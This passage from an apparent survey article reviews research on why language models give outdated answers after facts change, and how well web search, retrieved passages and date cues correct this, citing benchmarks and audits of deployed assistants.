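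The five models that knew the reform gave outdated answers to at most 5% of the same questions. Knowing about the reform may have helped them choose the right passage, but they also differed from the small models in size or developer. A fair test would compare models of similar size, only some of which had learned about the reform.

### Could the questions produce the result?

A cue that names the reform reveals that provinces have merged, so a model could guess a likely neighbour. The researchers checked this on models that had failed the knowledge test. Most didn't improve when the question named the reform, but MiniMax-M3 rose from 0% to 43% and two MiMo models rose from 0% to about 20%. Guessing can evidently produce many correct answers, and it may account for part of the score of a model that only just passed the 50% threshold. When the question gave only a date, which doesn't hint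 at a merger, the same three models stayed at 1% to 8%. The date cue is therefore the better choice, and the researchers mainly rely on it.

They also checked wards whose province had kept its name. A cue that made models guess should lower their scores on these wards, as it did for Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. For DeepSeek, GPT-6, GPT-5.5 and most of the larger Claude models that had learned about the reform, neither cue changed these scores by more than 3 points. Those models seem to have used what they had learned about particular provinces.

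Another objection is that the question prompts an old answer. Someone who asks about Xuyên Mộc district, which no longer exists, may want to know which province it used to be in. Even without the old province's name in the question, 19 of the 20 models gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards, so they weren't just repeating it. But the question still named an abolished district, which could have prompted the old answer.

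The researchers then asked about wards by their new names, without giving a district. They used 120 names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek still gave the old province for 82% of them and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 49%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province first for 85% to 93%, although both had given only the old province for most of the old addresses. The objection seems largely right for these two models, which appear to match the old or new terms used in the question, but it doesn't explain DeepSeek's results.

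Some of the improvement from adding a date may come from adding any text at all. When the question mentioned the old province, Claude Opus 5.5 named the new one first in 65% of answers, and adding an irrelevant prefix raised this to 92%. When the question didn't mention the old province, the same prefix made little difference to any model tested.

A study of one Vietnamese reform can't show, whatever its controls, that its findings hold for changed facts in general. For example, there may be less Vietnamese text about the reform than English text about a new president. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* partly fills this gap by testing thousands of unrelated changes in English, and *evolveQA* adds similar evidence from cloud services and disease outbreaks. Together, they make it likely that models also fail to use new facts they have learned about many other subjects. They don't show how often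 this happens, because each study selected its questions and models differently.

### Why would the old fact win?

The most common explanation is that the training text contains more statements of the old fact. People wrote about Bình Dương province for decades and about its merger for only months before a model's cutoff. The work on effective cutoffs showed that old copies of web pages add to the imbalance. *ViAdminShift* and *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* both propose this explanation, but neither measured how often the old and new facts appeared in the training text.

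A related proposal is that text from the last months before a cutoff is sparse, so a model learns the newest facts least well. Zhao and colleagues suggested this for Llama 2 but left it for later work. The office-holder study offers some indirect support. In its three larger models, conflicts were most common for changes from 2020 and 2021. Llama-3.1-8B, which has a later cutoff, also had many for changes from 2022 to 2024. This would be expected if recent changes were covered well enough for a model to learn them but not well enough to replace the old answers. The changes in those years may also have differed in some other way, such as how famous the people were.

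Across 13 base models, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by a model's verb tenses was within about ten months of its training cutoff on average. So a model may use the right tense for its cutoff and still give facts from several years before. This fits better with an explanation based on how much text there is about each fact than with the idea that the model treats some earlier year as the present.

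In a controlled experiment, *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) trained small models on invented biographies in which people changed jobs between 2000 and 2024, varying only the order of the records. Models that read the records by date did best on the period they had read last and poorly on the others. Models that read them in random order did reasonably well on every period. Training text for real models is usually closer to the random order, which would help models retain old facts alongside new ones. The experiment shows that order affects what models recall, but it didn't vary how often each fact appeared.

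*The Future of Facts* (2026) changed an invented fact partway through training by rewriting every sentence that stated it. The models then almost stopped writing the old answer, but when asked whether a given answer was true, they accepted both the old one and the new one. The old answer should persist more strongly in models trained on the real web, where old pages stay up and new ones rarely mention what they replace.

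The text-balance explanation could be tested directly by training identical models on different proportions of old and new statements, then asking each about the fact with and without a date. If the explanation is right, then as the share of new statements grows, models should answer the dated question correctly well before they switch to the new fact on the undated one.

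## Do search and up-to-date documents cure stale answers?

Most chat assistants can now search the web, so their answers no longer have to come from a model's weights alone. But an answer can still be stale if any of three steps fails. Suppose someone asks which team the baseball player Juan Soto plays for, and the model's training text ends before his move from the Yankees to the Mets. The model first has to search, although it already has an answer. The search then has to return a page written after the move. Finally, the model has to answer from that page, even if several older pages in the results match the answer it learned in training.

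### Deciding to search

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tests whether models search only when they need to, using 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about well-known facts, such as which agreement regulates the international trade in conventional arms. The other half are about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, such as which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. An assistant should search for the news but answer the well-known questions from memory, because searching takes time and money. Every question includes the option "Not enough information to answer".

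The test covered five commercial models, each using its own company's search tool. The table shows how often three of them searched. The last two columns divide the news questions by whether their wording pointed to the present, such as "2025" or "recent".

| Model | Well-known facts | All news questions | News, with a time cue | News, without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
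| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast distinguished the two kinds of question well, and each got 83% of the news questions right. Mistral Small rarely searched, but it was right 38 of the 39 times it did. On the 152 news questions where it didn't search, it chose "Not enough information" 90 times, gave the right answer 42 times and gave a wrong one 20 times. It apparently detected that it lacked many of the answers, but it didn't run the searches that would have supplied them.

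Pathirage and Srijomkwan summarize this behaviour in a score from −1 to 1. A model gains a point for each news question it searched for and got right, and loses a point for each one it didn't search for and either declined to answer, got wrong or got right for an unsound reason. The score is the total divided by the number of questions. GPT-5 mini scored 0.72 and Mistral Small −0.51. Declining to answer counts as no better than a wrong answer, which makes sense for judging tool use, but a user would usually prefer "Not enough information" to a false answer.

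Faults in the test software limit the comparison. The instructions told models to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received them. Grok 4 Fast received them and searched anyway, so the instructions alone can't explain why Mistral Small seldom searched. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the software recorded a search on every question whether or not one took place. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer after 64% of its recorded searches, often because it treated the date in the question as "future" or "fictional". Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that the search results never reached its final answer. The figures for Gemini and Claude therefore reveal little about when those models search.

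The effect of time cues matters more for changed facts. A cue appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one of the 200 well-known ones, so some of the models' apparent judgment was a response to wording. "Who runs Deutsche Telekom?" contains no cue and looks like a question about a well-known fact. The model has also learned an old answer to it, whereas it has none for yesterday's price of gold. Models may therefore search less often for changed facts than for uncued news. The benchmark can't show whether they do, because neither half consists of facts that changed after a model learned them.

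### Finding a current page

A search for a changed fact can easily return the old version, because a page that says Soto plays for the Yankees uses nearly the same words as one that says he plays for the Mets. To measure this, Ouyang and colleagues built a small search engine for their *HoH* benchmark. It searches 219,463 documents, including current and earlier versions of the Wikipedia articles on which the questions are based.

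When the engine ranked documents by matching words alone, the top five results included the outdated answer for 88.4% of questions and the current one for 87.1%. Ranking older documents lower cut the outdated share to 49.5% but also cut the current share to 70.2%, presumably because recently edited pages on other subjects now outranked the right one. Models that compare the meaning of passages also retrieved outdated answers along with current ones. One, BGE-M3, put the current passage in the top five for 73.1% of questions and an outdated one for 55.1%. Adding a second model to re-sort the results raised both figures.

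The old documents in this test are earlier versions of the same articles, so they resemble the current ones more closely than most old web pages do. Commercial search engines also use more than word matches and dates to rank results. They probably return outdated results less often, but we can't infer their rates from *HoH*.

A search that returns only outdated information can be worse than no search. When Ouyang and colleagues gave models neither the current nor the outdated passage, the models mostly answered that they didn't know. When the search results contained only the outdated passage, the models often gave the outdated answer confidently.

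In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the live web. They took 144 questions with fast-changing answers from three existing benchmarks, including 49 from FreshQA and 64 from SealQA. SealQA's writers had revised each of its questions until leading models failed it. Many of the 144 questions require a model to combine facts from several pages. The table shows the percentage correct for seven of the thirteen models.

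| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8 | 16.0 |

Search helped all thirteen models, but by very different amounts. The effect also depended on the search tool. GPT-5.4 reached 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% with Tavily and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. The last two scores are below the 48.6% it achieved with no search, so poor search results seem to have displaced correct answers the model could have given from memory. Qwen3.8-27B, which knew far fewer of the answers, improved with every tool.

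Hu and colleagues then looked for the cause of each failure. They checked whether the search had returned the necessary information, and reran the model with only the right pages. If it answered correctly, they ran it again with the other search results added back. For GPT-5.4, 27.8% of the failures they examined involved missing information, and 88.9% involved a failure to use the right pages. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.1% and 100%. One failure could count in both groups because the reruns supplied any page the search had missed. Finding the right pages was therefore the smaller problem for both models. The samples were probably small, though, since the percentages and significance tests are consistent with just 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

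This analysis excludes failures caused by the benchmark itself. Of the errors found in the reference answers, 76% arose because the correct answer had changed since it was recorded, so some of the models' low scores reflect an outdated answer key.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, reached the opposite conclusion about where answers go wrong. It sorted 1,497 wrong answers to questions about current news into eight categories. Two categories, one of which was failure to find relevant information, accounted for over 70% of the errors. Accuracy was about 90% for five of the six regional news services, but 79.3% for the Hindi one.

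The two results are compatible if the questions differed in difficulty. A model that finds the right page can usually read a simple answer off it, so most remaining errors on simple questions come from not finding the page. SealQA's questions are hard even when the model has the right page. The Stanford result is probably the better guide for everyday questions about changed facts, such as a player's club. *LiveSearchBench*'s low scores with retrieved passages also suggest that retrieval can be a serious obstacle for obscure subjects.

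### Old and new pages in the same results

To see what happens when a search returns both current and outdated answers, Ouyang and colleagues gave three open models two passages for each of 10,000 questions. One passage contained the current answer, and the other was either irrelevant or outdated. The prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the most recent information. The table shows the percentage of right and wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the model said it was unsure.

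| Model | Right, with irrelevant passage | Right, with outdated passage | Wrong, with irrelevant passage | Wrong, with outdated passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.2 | 83.0 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 68.1 | 4.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.8 | 55.6 | 3.5 | 21.7 |

One outdated passage lowered accuracy far more than an irrelevant one, even though its date was shown. The models also responded to the order of the passages as well as their dates. Llama-3.1-70B was right 90.1% of the time when the newest passage came first and 75.1% when it came last, while Qwen2.5-7B did better with the newest passage last (70.0%) than first (42.1%). A developer therefore can't choose one order that suits every model.

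Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify which passage was current. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93.2% of questions correctly when it judged both passages correctly, and 24.7% when it misjudged both. Mixed passages misled the small models in the Vietnamese study too.

Newer models seem to handle outdated pages better. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues turned web search off and gave models the right pages along with fixed sets of misleading ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

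| Pages supplied with the right ones | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a similar question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus false pages and old pages with new dates | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone lowered each model's score by about six percentage points. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can avoid such pages by choosing the newest one. They found that this shortcut would work for almost every question in *HoH*, because nearly all the misleading documents are older than the right one. On the web, the newest page may answer a slightly different question. For example, someone may ask who has won the most Album of the Year awards, counting producers and engineers. A 2026 page saying that Taylor Swift has the most wins of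 any artist is newer than an accurate page about an engineer, but it doesn't answer the question.

A website can also put a new date on an old article. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. When they swapped the web addresses of reliable and unreliable pages, it fell by 23.6 points. Relying so heavily on dates and addresses makes a model easy to mislead with a false label, although using them is sensible because the text of a page often gives no sign that it is out of date. Having GPT-5.4-mini judge each document's relevance and reliability before answering raised its score on the set with false pages and visible addresses from 43.1% to 57.6%, but slightly lowered its score when the misleading pages were merely outdated.

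### A passage against the model's memory

Even a single passage can conflict with what a model learned in training. Wallat and colleagues studied this conflict using WikiRecentChanges, their set of facts that changed in 2025 and facts that rarely or never change. For each fact, the language model Qwen3-14B wrote a short true passage and a false one that gave a plausible but wrong answer. For Soto's team, the true passage names the Mets and the false one names the Chicago White Sox. For his birthplace, the true passage names Santo Domingo and the false one names Havana.

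If a passage says that Soto has joined the Mets, a model should accept it, because players change teams and 2025 is after its training cutoff. If a passage says that he was born in Havana, a model that learned otherwise should reject it, because birthplaces don't change. The models had instructions to evaluate the passage critically and decide whether to use it or their memory. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer for the six reasoning models.

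| Model | Changed facts, from memory: right | Changed facts, true passage: right | Unchanged facts, from memory: right | Unchanged facts, false passage: right | Unchanged facts, false passage: followed it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.5 | 83.2 | 33.9 | 5.0 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 80.5 | 42.8 | 11.4 | 87.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.4 | 78.5 | 38.2 | 8.1 | 91.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.4 | 68.0 | 35.0 | 13.5 | 76.4 |
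| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.5 | 63.7 | 57.0 | 33.6 | 57.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 51.5 | – | 27.6 | 58.6 |

Giving the models a true passage corrected most of their stale answers. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on changed facts rose from 11.5% to 63.7%, and the smaller DeepSeek model's rose from 5.5% to 83.2%. The DeepSeek model would look like the best of the six models if they were judged only on changed facts.

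But it also followed 94.0% of the false passages about facts that don't change, and its accuracy on those facts fell from 33.9% to 5.0%. With small exceptions, the models that updated most readily also followed false passages most often. A model that copied every passage would score 100% on changed facts when given true passages, but it would also repeat every false one. A benchmark that supplies only true passages therefore can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that copies it.

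Following a false passage is sometimes reasonable. The DeepSeek model didn't know two thirds of the unchanged facts, so it often had no answer of its own to compare with the passage. However, Wallat and colleagues found that whether a model had known the answer made little difference to how often it accepted a passage. Knowing which facts change doesn't always help either, because it gives a model no reason to doubt a false passage that puts Soto at the White Sox. He could have moved there, so the model needs other evidence, such as the source of the passage or a second report.

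The table also shows that GPT-OSS-120B missed 36.3% of the changed facts even when given the right answer. At most 19.1% of its answers repeated what it had said from memory, so about half of those errors had some other cause.

### What the reasoning showed

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the models' written reasoning took into account that some facts change and others don't. Qwen3-14B classified each piece of reasoning, and its classifications matched people's 94% of the time. To meet a strict definition, the reasoning had to identify a conflict, address whether the fact could change, and use that to reach a decision. Depending on the model, 3% to 36% of the reasoning about changed facts met this definition, compared with at most 1.3% of the reasoning about unchanged facts.

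They then checked 1,000 pieces of reasoning per group for each part of the definition separately. The changed facts came with true passages and the unchanged facts with false ones. The table gives the percentage of pieces that contained each part.

| Part of the reasoning | Qwen3-8B, changed | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | GPT-OSS-120B, changed | GPT-OSS-120B, unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Notes that the passage conflicts with memory | 10.2 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 42.3 |
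| Considers whether the fact can change | 29.4 | 16.9 | 90.9 | 79.0 |
| Uses this to accept or reject the passage | 25.3 | 3.1 | 62.9 | 3.5 |

Qwen3-8B seldom detected a conflict, although the unchanged group included 500 questions that a model had answered correctly from memory. GPT-OSS-120B detected many more. For unchanged facts, it assessed whether the answer could change in 79.0% of cases but acted on this in only 3.5%. For example, it would often identify a birthplace as permanent and still accept a new one.

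Prompting the models to consider change affected their reasoning more than their answers. Wallat and colleagues added the current date and the model's cutoff to the prompt, and asked the model to consider whether the answer would change over time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of reasoning about changed facts that met the strict definition rose from 20% to 61%, and accuracy with true passages rose from 63.7% to 74.5%. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose more, from 51.5% to 71.6%. But GPT-OSS-120B still followed 57.5% of false passages about unchanged facts, and GPT-OSS-20B followed 62.7%, up from 58.6%. The prompt seems to have made the models more likely to accept new information without making them better at rejecting false information.

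Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not describe the process that produces its answer, so the table is better evidence of what models write than of why they answer as they do. The experiment also gave models one passage at a time, without a web address or a competing source. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such clues strongly affect models, so an assistant with real search results might reject more false passages than these models did.

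### Does a new fact carry over to related ones?

A model that accepts a new fact may still give old answers to questions that depend on it. If its prompt names a new US president, for example, its answer about the president's spouse should change too. To test this, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) built the TempRIPPLE benchmark, described in *文脈内知識は LLMの信念体系に整合的に統合されるか？* (roughly, "Is knowledge in the prompt coherently integrated into a language model's beliefs?"). It combines 1,680 current and former answers from Wikidata, such as successive presidents, with 35,198 related facts. Four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answered four-option questions with and without a sentence stating the new fact. The table gives their accuracy range.

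| Question | Example | Without the new fact | With the new fact |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New fact | The most recent US president | 56–63% | 96–99% |
| Related to the new fact | That president's spouse | 51–59% | 80–84% |
| Old fact | The previous US president | 60–72% | 58–70% |
| Related to the old fact | The previous president's spouse | 55–72% | 53–64% |

The models almost always accepted the new fact, but got 14 to 20 percentage points fewer of the related questions right. Niwa and colleagues conclude that the models learn the new fact without fully integrating it with their existing knowledge. Another possible explanation is that the models lacked information about the new president's spouse. The test can't separate the two because it doesn't ask for the same related fact with the new president's name in the question.

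The new fact also lowered accuracy on the old ones by 1 to 3 points. This drop is small but unnecessary, because who the previous president was doesn't conflict with who the new one is. The four-option format, with wrong options drawn at random from other questions, probably makes the models look better than they would in conversation.

### Tests of deployed assistants

People mostly use finished products, in which the company has already chosen the model, the search tool and the instructions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is the largest test of how such products handle news. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists evaluated 2,709 responses and found at least one significant problem in 45% and a significant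 accuracy problem in 20%.

Some of the assistants' wrong answers were out of date. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that the Pope was Francis, who had already died. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, assistants also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had taken over.

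The study doesn't show how common such answers were. According to the press release from EBU (2025), the 20% figure covers invented details as well as outdated information. The results for individual questions give only a hint. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of responses about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which was still changing, but in only 9% of responses about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

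Full Fact, Britain's leading fact-checking charity, has since begun a similar project that treats timeliness as a separate criterion. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, researchers asked several chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which can matter a good deal to someone checking what benefits they are entitled to.

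Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* gives an actual count, though it comes from a marketing site and is less rigorous. In July 2026, 15 assistants each answered 50 questions in both German and English. Forty-four questions concerned recent changes, such as new office holders, laws and prices, and six concerned things that had stayed the same. The assistants gave 242 outdated or wrong answers about the changes and none about the unchanged facts. The site reports this as 16% of all 1,500 answers, which is about 18% of the answers about changes.

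Products differed widely in how many of their 100 answers were outdated or wrong: none for Claude, eight for ChatGPT, 20 for Google's AI Mode and 52 for Copilot. The same product could also give different answers in different languages. ChatGPT gave the current rate of German sales tax on restaurant meals when asked in German, but the old rate when asked in English. Some stale answers carried a current date. Mistral, for instance, said that Germany's national public transport ticket cost €49 "in 2026", when the price had risen to €63.

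These counts are rough because one person scored the answers and most of the test ran only once. The author calls the results directional. Not all 242 were stale, since Perplexity gave a figure for Germany's tax-free allowance that matched neither the current year nor the previous one. The six unchanged facts were too few and too well known to show that assistants never invent a change.

According to the author, assistants that searched for every question stayed current, while those that relied on memory did not. But Copilot visibly searched the web and still did worst. Without a record of the pages it found, nobody can tell whether its searches returned old information or it failed to use new information.
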